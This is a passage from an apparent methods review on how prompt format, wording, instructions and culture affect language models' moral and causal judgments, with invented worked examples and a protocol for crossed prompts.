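The biases varied in strength between models. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported GPT-4o as an exception to the lean towards "no" in the second study. In the fourth study, the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without chat training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues therefore think the biases probably come from training for chatbot use, although they compared only one family of models.

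### Taking a yes–no answer apart

A model may answer "no" too often for several reasons, and reversing the question does not distinguish between them. When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", "no" is the last option and also rejects whatever the question proposes. The model might therefore favour the last option, the word "no", or rejecting proposals in general.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by collecting 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials. The ten models, from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, ran with 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The analysis divides an answer into four parts:

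- Stance is whether the model favours the act.
- Position is a pull towards the option that comes first or last.
- Word is a pull towards "yes" or "no" as a word.
- Verdict is a pull towards affirming or rejecting whatever the question proposes.

One dilemma is whether to allow medically assisted suicide. One prompt asks whether the model approves of the act, and a second changes only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". To separate the verdict from the words "yes" and "no", another set of prompts replaces them with the letters A and B. Either letter can stand for yes, and the letter for yes can come first or second. With the two verbs, this makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. The table shows invented results for one model, in percent. "Support" is the share of answers in favour of allowing assisted suicide, so for the "oppose" prompts it is the share of "no" answers.

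| Verb | Letter for yes | Place of yes | Answers meaning yes | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | A | First | 90 | 90 |
| Approve | A | Second | 78 | 78 |
| Approve | B | First | 82 | 82 |
| Approve | B | Second | 70 | 70 |
| Oppose | A | First | 50 | 50 |
| Oppose | A | Second | 38 | 62 |
| Oppose | B | First | 42 | 58 |
| Oppose | B | Second | 30 | 70 |

Each effect is a difference between averages. The model says yes to 80% of the "approve" prompts and 40% of the "oppose" prompts, so it leans in favour. Across all eight prompts it says yes 60% of the time, and the verdict effect is the 10 points by which this exceeds a consistent model's rate. It says yes 66% of the time when yes comes first and 54% when it comes second. The letters matter least, with 64% when A means yes and 56% when B does. Support averages 70%, but a researcher who used only one prompt could have reported a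 figure as low as 50% or as high as 90%.

When the answers are the words "yes" and "no", the word and the verdict always go together, and only their order can vary independently. These prompts therefore measure the stance, the position effect, and the sum of the word and verdict effects. The lettered prompts measure the verdict effect without the words.

The next table converts some of Huang's estimates into the percentage of affirmative answers, averaged over the "approve" and "oppose" wordings. A consistent model would score 50%. All three models ran without reasoning.

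| | Words, "yes" first | Words, both orders | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 30 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 15 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 49 | 71 |

Haiku answered "yes" 13% of the time when "yes" came first and an estimated 46% when "no" came first, so much of its apparent bias towards "no" was a bias towards the last option. Sonnet was still strongly biased towards "no" when the order was balanced, but not when letters replaced the words, although that last result comes from only 11 dilemmas. Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, but with letters it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time, so it often answered "yes" both to approving of an act and to opposing it.

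These figures depend on how the question is reversed. "Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, because someone with no opinion could say no to both. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead, as Cheung and colleagues had done, Luna's 71% fell to about 57%, not clearly different from 50%. Haiku's 13% fell to 3%, a stronger lean towards "no". A published yes–no bias therefore reflects both the model and how the question was reversed.

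The choice of dilemmas also matters. The bias disappeared when a model strongly favoured one side, but the two questions gave very different results when its stance was close to neutral. A test made up of easy cases can therefore miss a large bias that would affect contested ones.

Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove them all. At the highest reasoning setting, Sonnet 4.6 lost its position effect but kept its word effect. Luna's ordinary yes–no result hardly changed with more reasoning, although its verdict effect fell by about half. Even when asked to reason at the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

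Another way to avoid the problem is to let the model state its decision in its own words. Huang did this and had separate judge models from two families classify the replies. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of replies, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The stances in these replies had a median correlation of 0.87 with the tested models' numerical ratings of the same acts.

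### Order and labels in a choice between two options

Questions that don't ask for a yes or no have similar problems. In *Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) found that the order and labels of the options both bias models' answers. Their experiments tested similarity judgments, not moral ones. Averaging the answers over every combination of order and label removed both biases.

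In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found the same kind of sensitivity in moral choices. Merely changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the models' answers. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Averaging can also hide how unstable the answers are. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, such as a betrayal and an unfair act. They used six sets of stories and presented every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the implied ranking of moral values in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, Grok ranked violations involving physical harm first of seven with one order and sixth with the other. Yet when the researchers averaged over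 all the sets and orders, four of the five models appeared to have coherent and nearly identical rankings. An average over formats is a better estimate than a single prompt, but it should be reported with the spread.

### Rewriting the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how the wording of the story itself affects models' verdicts. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the post in the first or third person without the forum's typical language. Four models then judged whether the writer, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. A flip is a verdict that differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original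 post.

The table shows flip rates in percent. The first column is the share of original posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. The last two columns use the original text with different instructions.

| | Three runs disagree | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 39.0 |
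| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| All four | 8.3 | 7.5 | 24.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

A flip rate is hard to interpret without the first column, because a model that sometimes changes its verdict on an unchanged prompt would have produced some of the flips without any edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits falls within the models' self-disagreement of 4% to 13%, while the 24.3% for changes in point of view clearly exceeds it.

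The two rates are not quite comparable, however, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict. Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the less common one with probability e. Three runs disagree with probability

1 − (1 − e)³ − e³ = 3e(1 − e).

With e = 0.03, that is 8.7%, but a single new run differs from the usual verdict only about 3% of the time. The average self-disagreement of 8.3% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of about 3% if all posts are equally stable, or about 5.5% if all the disagreement comes from posts on which the model is evenly split. Surface edits produced a flip rate of 7.5%, so they probably changed some verdicts. For GPT-4.1, rerunning alone would flip at most 2.6% of verdicts, well below the 7.3% that flipped after surface edits. For DeepSeek, rerunning could flip as many as 8.9%, so the 8.2%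 that flipped after edits may be entirely noise. A simpler check would be to run each original post once more and count flips the same way as for the edited posts.

Point of view has too large an effect for this correction to matter. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts and first-person retellings flipped 21.3%. These versions also replaced the forum's question with "Am I at fault?" or its equivalent, so perspective may not be the only cause of the flips. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs neutral third-person retellings with verdicts from people who had read the original posts.

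Some changes in wording add information, so a different verdict is not necessarily an error. In one post, the writer questions his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When his closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming no one to blaming him. A person might also judge him more harshly for seeming so sure of himself.

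### Changing the instructions

The last two columns of the table come from prompts that kept the story unchanged. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers usually put general directions for a model, changed 22.5%. When the researchers sent only the post, with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. The share of replies that blamed the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict.

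Part of this last change may come from sorting free replies into categories. Two human annotators who did the same task agreed on 66% of replies when using all five categories, and on 89% when deciding only whether the writer was at fault. The free replies in Huang's study were easier to classify, probably because the model was instructed to commit to one course of action.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than any change to the story, but the two sets of results come from different samples. The instruction tests used posts split equally among four GPT-4.1 verdicts. In the full set, over half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable, with 8.9% changing after edits to the story. Verdicts that everyone was at fault changed 50.6% of the time. The instruction tests therefore had a much larger share of unstable cases, which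 would make more verdicts change even if instructions mattered no more than edits to the story. Each model's figure also comes from only 100 posts, so it has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

Four reasoning models were not immune to changes in the instructions. Their overall flip rate in these tests was 19.4%.

### Text that has nothing to do with the dilemma

An unrelated passage before the story can also change the answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added short descriptions of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant experiences, such as a picnic or a foul smell. In dilemmas with a clearly preferable option, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would follow the moral rule by over 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral passages lowered it too, which means that much of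 the drop came from adding any text at all. Compared with neutral passages, the largest average drop in any of the four models was a little over 10 points. GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's behaviour did not change significantly in most comparisons.

### What each response scale records

Researchers also choose how finely a model or a person can answer. With a yes-or-no question, the answer shows only whether a judgment passes some threshold, not by how much. If everyone rates an act's acceptability at 60 out of 100, everyone might call it acceptable. If 60% of people rate it 100 and the rest rate it 0, the mean is also 60, but only 60% would call it acceptable. Researchers therefore can't treat a model's average slider rating of 60 as equivalent to a 60% share of yes answers.

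The scores also depend on how researchers count replies that don't fit the answer format. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, the researchers asked o1-mini 1,000 times whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. It said yes in 40.1% of replies, said no in 19.4%, and refused or avoided a clear answer in the other 40.5%. Of the clear answers, 67% were yes. Only the 67% figure could be compared with a survey in which people had to answer yes or no.

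In causal judgments, a forced choice between two people can hide whether respondents think both caused the outcome or neither did. When Livengood and colleagues removed the office policy from the computer story, people were reluctant to say that either Lauren or Jane had caused the crash. If required to choose one, they might have split evenly, which would have looked the same as if they thought both women were causes.

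Scales with a few labelled steps can record partial blame, but they still have the problem of differing thresholds seen in SAB-Bench. Sliders avoid this problem, although models may use only a few of the available values, as they did in Grizzard and colleagues' study.

The length of the scale seems to matter little for ratings of moral acceptability. Huang had the models rate each act on scales from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and varied the question and which end of the scale meant approval. About 90% of the variation in a typical model's ratings of the same dilemma came from these changes of format and 10% from repeated runs. The table shows how much of the variation from format each change accounted for.

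| Change | Share of the variation from format |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the act is acceptable, is right or should happen | 44.6% |
| Reversing the direction of the scale | 19.9% |
| The combination of these two | 25.3% |
| Using 0–100 in place of 0–10 | 2–3% |

The result in the first row is only partly a fault in the models, since an act can be acceptable without being what someone should do. Ratings were more stable than yes–no answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between rating formats, while the yes–no bias was as large as 0.91.

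Researchers have tested causation much less than permissibility. The format experiments in this section measure judgments of approval, acceptability, wrongness or fault, not causation. None compares a model's ratings of degrees of blame across yes-or-no, four-step and slider formats. The results for acceptability may not carry over to these judgments. O'Neill and colleagues found that people's causal ratings tend to cluster at the two ends and the middle of the scale, so a yes-or-no question could lose the middle group while a scale with a few steps preserves it. Average ratings can't show whether models' causal ratings form the same three clusters.

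### Giving people the same variants

People's answers depend on the format too. In Livengood and colleagues' experiment, people were much more willing to call the mainframe a cause when they also rated Lauren and Jane. If a model had rated only the mainframe and been compared with people who rated all three, the effect of the format would have looked like a difference between people and models.

One solution is to copy the human experiment exactly. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet the original wording, options and rating scales. Models and people then get the same prompts, but the format can still shift their answers by different amounts. To measure that difference, researchers have to give both groups several versions of each dilemma.

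Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added morally relevant details to dilemmas. The additions stressed the good consequences of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of one's family. Most of the 22 models responded most to consequences. The 132 people, who judged 20 of the scenarios, responded most to family, which raised their support for breaking the rule by 12.2 points, compared with 8.3 for consequences. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether it responded to the same additions as people did, although 20 scenarios are too few to compare individual models precisely.

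### A protocol for crossed prompts

A researcher can apply these lessons without collecting a million answers:

1. Decide which judgment to measure. "Did she cause it?", "Is she to blame?" and "Was it permissible?" need separate results, not an average.
2. List the features of the format that should not matter, such as the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Write a prompt for every combination. Adding a second, carefully checked retelling of the story doubles the number of prompts.
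3. Run each prompt several times with the same settings, and count refusals and unclear replies as separate outcomes.
4. Assign people at random to the same prompts.
5. Report the average, the range across prompts and the effect of each feature. Choosing the prompt that agrees best with people, as in MoCa's prompt search, requires testing it on new stories.

The runs then make it possible to separate variation between prompts from variation between runs. Let qⱼ be the share of runs of prompt j that support the act, q̄ the average of these shares, J the number of prompts and m the number of runs of each. The observed variance between prompts is

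s² = Σ(qⱼ − q̄)² / (J − 1).

Chance variation between runs contributes an expected w to this variance, where w is the average of qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) / (m − 1) over the prompts. The variance due to the prompts themselves is therefore approximately s² − w.

Suppose the researcher ran each of the eight prompts about assisted suicide 50 times and got the support shares in the invented table, which range from 50% to 90%. Then s² is 0.0174 and w is 0.0040, so the variance between prompts is 0.0134. The corresponding standard deviations are 11.6 percentage points between prompts and 6.3 points from sampling 50 runs per prompt.

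The standard error of the 70% average is √(s²/J), or 4.7 points, if the eight prompts represent others the researcher could have written. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give 2.3 points and overstate the precision, which is the kind of error that effective sample size corrects. The table shows how more runs or prompts would affect the standard error, assuming new prompts vary as much as the first eight.

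| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 500 | 4,000 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 50 | 800 | 3.3 |

Now suppose that people given the same prompts support the act 66% of the time when the verb is "approve" and 62% when it is "oppose". Changing the verb from "approve" to "oppose" lowers people's support by 4 points and the model's by 20, from 80% to 60%. On average, the model's support is 6 points higher than people's (70% against 64%). A researcher using only the first prompt would have found it 24 points higher than people's, and one using only the fifth would have found it 12 points lower.

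## Asking for the model's verdict or for a prediction of what people say

A model may reasonably give different answers to "Did Claire cause the crash?" and "Would most people say that Claire caused the crash?", whereas changing "approve" to "oppose" should not change which side it supports. In one BIG-bench story, Claire has told her brother Daniel not to log on to her computer, because it will crash if both of them use it at once. They log on at the same time and it crashes. The label for "Did Claire cause the computer crash?" is "No". A model that counts every necessary event as a cause would say yes if asked for its own verdict, but should say no if asked what people would say. These answers are consistent because the model can apply its own theory of causation and still predict that people would disagree.

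BIG-bench asks the model to predict people's answers. Its prompt begins "How would a typical person answer each of the following questions about causation?", even when the question is about intention. MoCa asks the question directly, as in "Did Jane cause the computer to crash?" Its appendix doesn't print the full prompt, but it shows that people had to choose yes or no even when unsure, while chat models could also reply "not sure".

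BIG-Bench Extra Hard reuses nearly all of MoCa's causal stories but asks for the majority's answer. The published scores can't show how this change affected the results, because the two studies tested different models.

### Three requests for a prediction

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question about a story and 40% answer no. The table shows the ideal reply to three requests about people's answers, with the model's own verdict for comparison.

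| Request | Ideal reply | Ideal result over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| How would a typical person answer? | "Yes" | "Yes" every time |
| What percentage of people would say yes? | "60%" | "60%" every time |
| Answer as one person picked at random | "Yes" or "No" | "Yes" in 60% of runs |
| What is your own verdict? | Not determined by the split | Not determined by the split |

A model that says no in 40% of its runs has answered the third request perfectly and the first one badly. If it says yes with probability q, its chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

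0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest when q is 1. Variation between runs is therefore an error when the question is about the typical person.

A stated percentage is the easiest of the three to score. Let s be the stated share and let y be one person's answer, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expected squared error is

E[(s − y)²] = (s − 0.6)² + 0.24.

The expected error is lowest at s = 0.6, where it is 0.24, and rises to 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. Because the true share gets the best score on average, a researcher with only a few human answers per story can still compare forecasters over many stories. When the model answers as a random person, a single reply gives almost no information about its share of yes answers, so a researcher needs many runs to estimate that share.

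The "typical person" is also hard to define on a rating scale, where the average can be a rating that nobody chose. Asking the model what percentage of people would choose each rating avoids this problem.

### Forecasting experiments

In the largest test of prediction, the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict treatment effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples. They gave the model descriptions of hypothetical respondents together with the experimental text and the survey question, and asked how such people would respond. They then compared the simulated answers between conditions to get a predicted effect for each treatment. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and were as good as or better than those of human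 forecasters.

*Nature* published the final version in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It adds a second archive of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects. The correlations in this archive were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. In a commentary on the *Nature* paper, the economist Bickley notes that the model's predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones. A psychologist could still use the predictions to choose which of five messages will work best, but not to plan a sample size. The number of participants needed is proportional to 1/d², where d is the effect size, so doubling d cuts the planned sample to a quarter of what the study needs. A study planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect would have about a 29% chance of detecting the real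 one.

A model can also predict an effect well without predicting people's answers well. Suppose 80% of people call Jane a cause when she breaks the rule and 40% do when she follows it. A model that predicts 60% and 20% gets the 40-point effect exactly right, but both of its shares are 20 points too low. It still predicts the majority answer correctly in both cases. If the true shares were 65% and 25%, the same error would make it predict that most people say no in the first case, when most say yes.

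*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. It was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, so a result for one model may not hold for another, even from the same company.

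### Forecasting norms and choices

Everyday norms are closer to moral judgment. In *AI models exceed individual human accuracy in predicting everyday social norms*, Strimling and colleagues (2025) had models predict how appropriate people would rate a behaviour, on average, in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average than any participant's ratings were. But the participants were giving their own opinions, so somebody who thinks that singing on a bus is fine, and knows that most people disagree, would count as a poor predictor. A fairer comparison would ask people to estimate the average too. The models also made systematic errors that were correlated across models, so combining several models would not remove them.

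*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) reports a more general error, found by comparing models with a large dataset of human choices between gambles. Both when simulating people and when predicting their choices, the models followed expected value (the average payoff weighted by probability) more closely than people do. For example, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so a model that assumes people choose rationally predicts that they will prefer it to a certain $45, although many people would take the $45.

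The same study found that people also tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their behaviour, and that models' inferences from other people's choices correlated highly with those people make. A model can therefore match people's expectations of each other and still mispredict what they do. If something similar holds for blame, models might underestimate how much bad luck adds to it, but the gambling data can't show that.

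### Stating a split or sampling from it

Suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" to a question. A model might predict that share exactly but answer "yes" in 95 of 100 runs when told to answer as a random person, so the sampled share would be 35 points too high. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested for this difference in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* by having models express a group's opinions as percentages, as a list of simulated answers, or through the probabilities of the answer tokens. The models described the distribution of opinions more accurately than they simulated it.

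Studies that only sample a model's own answers can underestimate what it could report about human disagreement. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected 25 to 30 human ratings for each of 210 everyday inferences. For example, participants read that there was an accident on the highway and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that traffic was worse than usual. Eight reasoning models rated each inference 30 times. Gemini-3's ratings varied less than people's on every item, and the other models' ratings almost never varied more. Giving the models personas had little effect. Raising the temperature often made models produce endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's.

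However, the models were giving their own likelihood ratings, and nobody had told them to represent a population. A consistent judge asked the same question 30 times would answer 80 every time. The narrow spread is a serious problem for a researcher who uses the runs as participants, but it doesn't show whether the same models could have predicted the spread of people's ratings. The human ratings would be a good target for that test, because a new group of participants gave average ratings that had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages on the 30 repeated items.

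Adjusting the temperature also has a limit. On a yes-or-no question, it can move the model's shares towards or away from 50%, but it can't change which answer leads. If 90% of people say yes and the model favours no, the best setting gives a 50–50 split, which is still 40 points off. Jo measured this limit on US opinion questions. Using the human answers to choose the best temperature for each question reduced the average distance from those answers from 0.22 to 0.11. That is only slightly better than the 0.13 that Jo's training achieved on new questions without using their human answers.

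Training on individual answers can also teach a model how people's answers divide. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two models on individual responses from open social science experiments. The models' predictions were 12.1% and 13.2% closer to the human distributions than GPT-4o's. Individual answers are enough because the usual training penalty is cross-entropy, which is also one of MoCa's scores. If 60% of the training answers to a question are yes, the average penalty is smallest when the model gives yes a probability of 0.6.

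Without such training, simulated respondents still tend to agree with each other too much. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that they made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

### Results the model may have seen

The papers behind MoCa's stories appeared between 1976 and 2021, so a model's training data may include the stories, the human results and many discussions of both. This matters most when the researcher asks the model to predict what people say, because the published result is the answer to that question. A model could reproduce that result from memory without being able to predict people's judgments of a new story.

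The best safeguard against memorisation is to test the model on experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended. In the *Nature* study, correlations remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted by then, so memorised results cannot account for GPT-4's overall performance. Researchers can also collect predictions before the data exist. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted people's answers months before they gave them.

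Even when a test story is new, a model may answer by applying a rule it learned from psychology papers, such as that people tend to blame unusual events. That rule is useful knowledge about people, but it has exceptions. In one BIG-bench story, a building's climate control turns on when the staff of both a travel agency and a design studio have arrived. One day the studio's staff arrive unexpectedly early, at the same time as the agency's, and the labeled answer is that the studio's staff caused it to turn on. In another version, the staff of either office would be enough, and the labeled answer is that the studio's staff did not cause it. A model that applied the rule to both versions would get the second one wrong.

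A model's error may be higher on new experiments than on published ones because the new ones are harder to predict. Human forecasters who don't know the results provide a check. Suppose a model's average error is 5 percentage points on published stories and 12 on new ones, while the forecasters' is 10 and 11. The model's error rises by 7 points and the forecasters' by 1, so about 6 points of the model's increase may come from its familiarity with the published stories. This estimate assumes that any extra difficulty in the new stories raises both errors by the same amount.

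### Putting both questions to one model

MoCa, SAB-Bench and the BIG-bench task each use one kind of request, so none shows how far a model's verdicts differ from its predictions. Liu and colleagues compared simulation with prediction, but for gambles rather than causal or moral judgments. An experiment on causation and blame would need new stories. One group of people would give their own verdicts, and another would predict the majority's. The model would get each request in a separate conversation, because an earlier answer can influence the next one.

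The invented results below are for 100 yes-or-no stories. Each entry is a number of stories.

| | Model predicts the majority correctly | Model predicts it incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict matches the majority | 60 | 5 |
| Own verdict differs from the majority | 25 | 10 |

This model's own verdict matches the majority's on 65 stories, and it correctly predicts the majority's verdict on 85. On 25 stories, it disagrees with the majority but predicts their verdict correctly. A benchmark that asked only for verdicts would count those 25 as failures to match people, and one that asked only for predictions would not show that the model disagrees.

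On the 10 stories in the last cell, the model wrongly predicts that most people share its verdict. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A model that always predicted that people agreed with it would have no stories in the top right or bottom left cells, so its two scores would be the same.

Stated percentages would allow a finer test. For each story k, let fₖ be the predicted share of yes answers, pₖ the actual share, and vₖ the model's own verdict, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A researcher could then fit

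fₖ = a + b·pₖ + c·vₖ.

If c is 0.15, then for stories on which people were equally divided, the model predicts a share 15 percentage points higher when its own verdict is yes than when it is no. Collecting 100 human verdicts per story for the main human sample would cost about $4,900 at the price MoCa paid per answer.

### Which question to ask

A person who asks a chatbot whether she or her sister was at fault normally gets a verdict. Neither she nor the company running the chatbot could infer that verdict from a high score at predicting what people say. To find out how a deployed model judges people, researchers have to ask for its judgment.

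Agreement with people may not be the right standard for a model's own verdict. Nie and colleagues point out that people's moral intuitions have well-documented biases that we wouldn't want a model to copy. But a model asked to predict people's answers has to reproduce those biases. If people blame a driver more because a child happened to run into the road, a good prediction includes that extra blame, even if it is unjustified.

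Verdicts and predictions are harder to separate for causation, because "cause" is an ordinary word whose meaning depends partly on how people use it. A model that says Claire caused the crash, in the sense that her login was necessary, could mislead a user who takes the answer as an accusation. This is a reason to expect verdicts and predictions to be closer for causation than for permissibility, at least where people largely agree on how to use the word. When people split 60–40 on a story, there may be no shared usage for the verdict to follow.

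In research on people, it is natural to ask the model to predict what people say, but these predictions work better alongside human data than in place of them. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) calls replacing participants with simulated ones unreliable, and mainly studies ways to use predictions without replacing participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two strategies for drawing valid conclusions about people. One tries to make simulated answers interchangeable with human answers, and the other collects some human answers and uses them to correct the simulated ones.

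A simple version of the correction works as follows. Suppose a researcher has predictions fₖ for N stories and human shares pₖ for a random n of them. The estimated average share of yes answers is

(1/N) Σ fₖ + (1/n) Σ (pₖ − fₖ),

where the first sum covers all the stories and the second only those with human answers. If the predictions for 10,000 stories average 62%, and people's shares on 100 of those stories are 6 points lower than predicted on average, the corrected estimate is 56%.

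The correction removes a constant error in the predictions, and the precision of the result depends on the remaining errors. If the standard deviation across stories is 20 points for people's shares and 10 points for the prediction errors, the standard error is about 1 point. Using the human answers alone, it would be 2 points, and reducing it to 1 would require human answers to 400 stories. If the prediction errors varied more than the human shares, adding the predictions would make the estimate worse.

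## Cultural differences: the Moral Machine and the weight given to intention

A prediction of what most people would say depends on which people are meant. MoCa's participants all lived in the US or the UK. A model that agrees with them may disagree with people elsewhere, but only if people elsewhere judge differently.

The largest body of evidence that moral judgments differ between cultures comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected 39.6 million decisions about self-driving cars from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, women or men, young or old, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The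 program also randomised whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This random assignment makes the average marginal component effect a sound measure here, whereas MoCa could only approximate it.

Worldwide, people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. In a forced choice between the two, the probabilities add up to 100%, so people spared the young about 74.5% of the time.

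The researchers then used people's answers to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster included countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster included Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The same clusters appeared among participants who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them.

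The participants chose to visit the site, and nobody made sure that they resembled their country's population. Awad and colleagues think they more closely resembled its internet-connected, tech-savvy members. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each finished one session, they answered about 202 dilemmas focused on age, which gives the share of answers sparing the young a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Still, random differences in who visited would not explain why countries that differed more from the US in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, also tended to differ more from it on the site (a rank correlation of 0.49).

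### How much an honest mistake excuses

The Moral Machine measures whom people would save, not whom they blame. The main evidence on blame comes from *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), for which Barrett and colleagues read the same stories to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones. In one story, a man puts insecticide in a local water source, either knowing that it is poisonous or believing that it is safe. In another, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either on purpose or by mistake.

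People in Los Angeles treated a reasonable mistake as an almost complete excuse. People in most of the other societies treated it as less of an excuse, and in some, they judged the man who poisoned the water by mistake to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who did it knowingly. *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, from Cognition and Culture, reports that participants on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, judged a series of wrongs equally harshly whether or not they were intentional.

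In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue, partly from the same data, against concluding that some cultures simply ignore intentions. The effect of intention varied about as much between the four kinds of wrong as between the ten societies. Differences in how severely societies rated particular wrongs, regardless of intention, accounted for about twice as much variation as either. Every society also accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence.

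In Madagascar, the weight people give to intention depends on the kind of wrong. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. But if someone kills a neighbour's chicken, they expect an apology and restitution for an accident, and punitive damages if it was deliberate. A model that had learned "people in Madagascar disregard intentions" would predict the response to incest correctly but not the response to the chicken.

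### Six numbers for a country and a model

Most of the model studies use the Moral Machine. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 of its dilemmas as text, translated them into 107 languages and presented each with the two groups in both orders, making 98,440 prompts. To discourage refusals, they wrote the start of the model's reply, which said roughly that the car should save one of the two groups.

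For each of the six contrasts, they calculated how often the model saved the humans, the larger group, the women, the young, the fit and those of higher status. These six shares form the model's preference vector. The human data give a vector of the same kind for each country. With hᵢ for the human share on contrast i and mᵢ for the model's, the misalignment score is the ordinary distance between the two vectors:

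d = √Σ(hᵢ − mᵢ)².

It runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. A gap of 0.245 on all six contrasts gives a score of 0.6.

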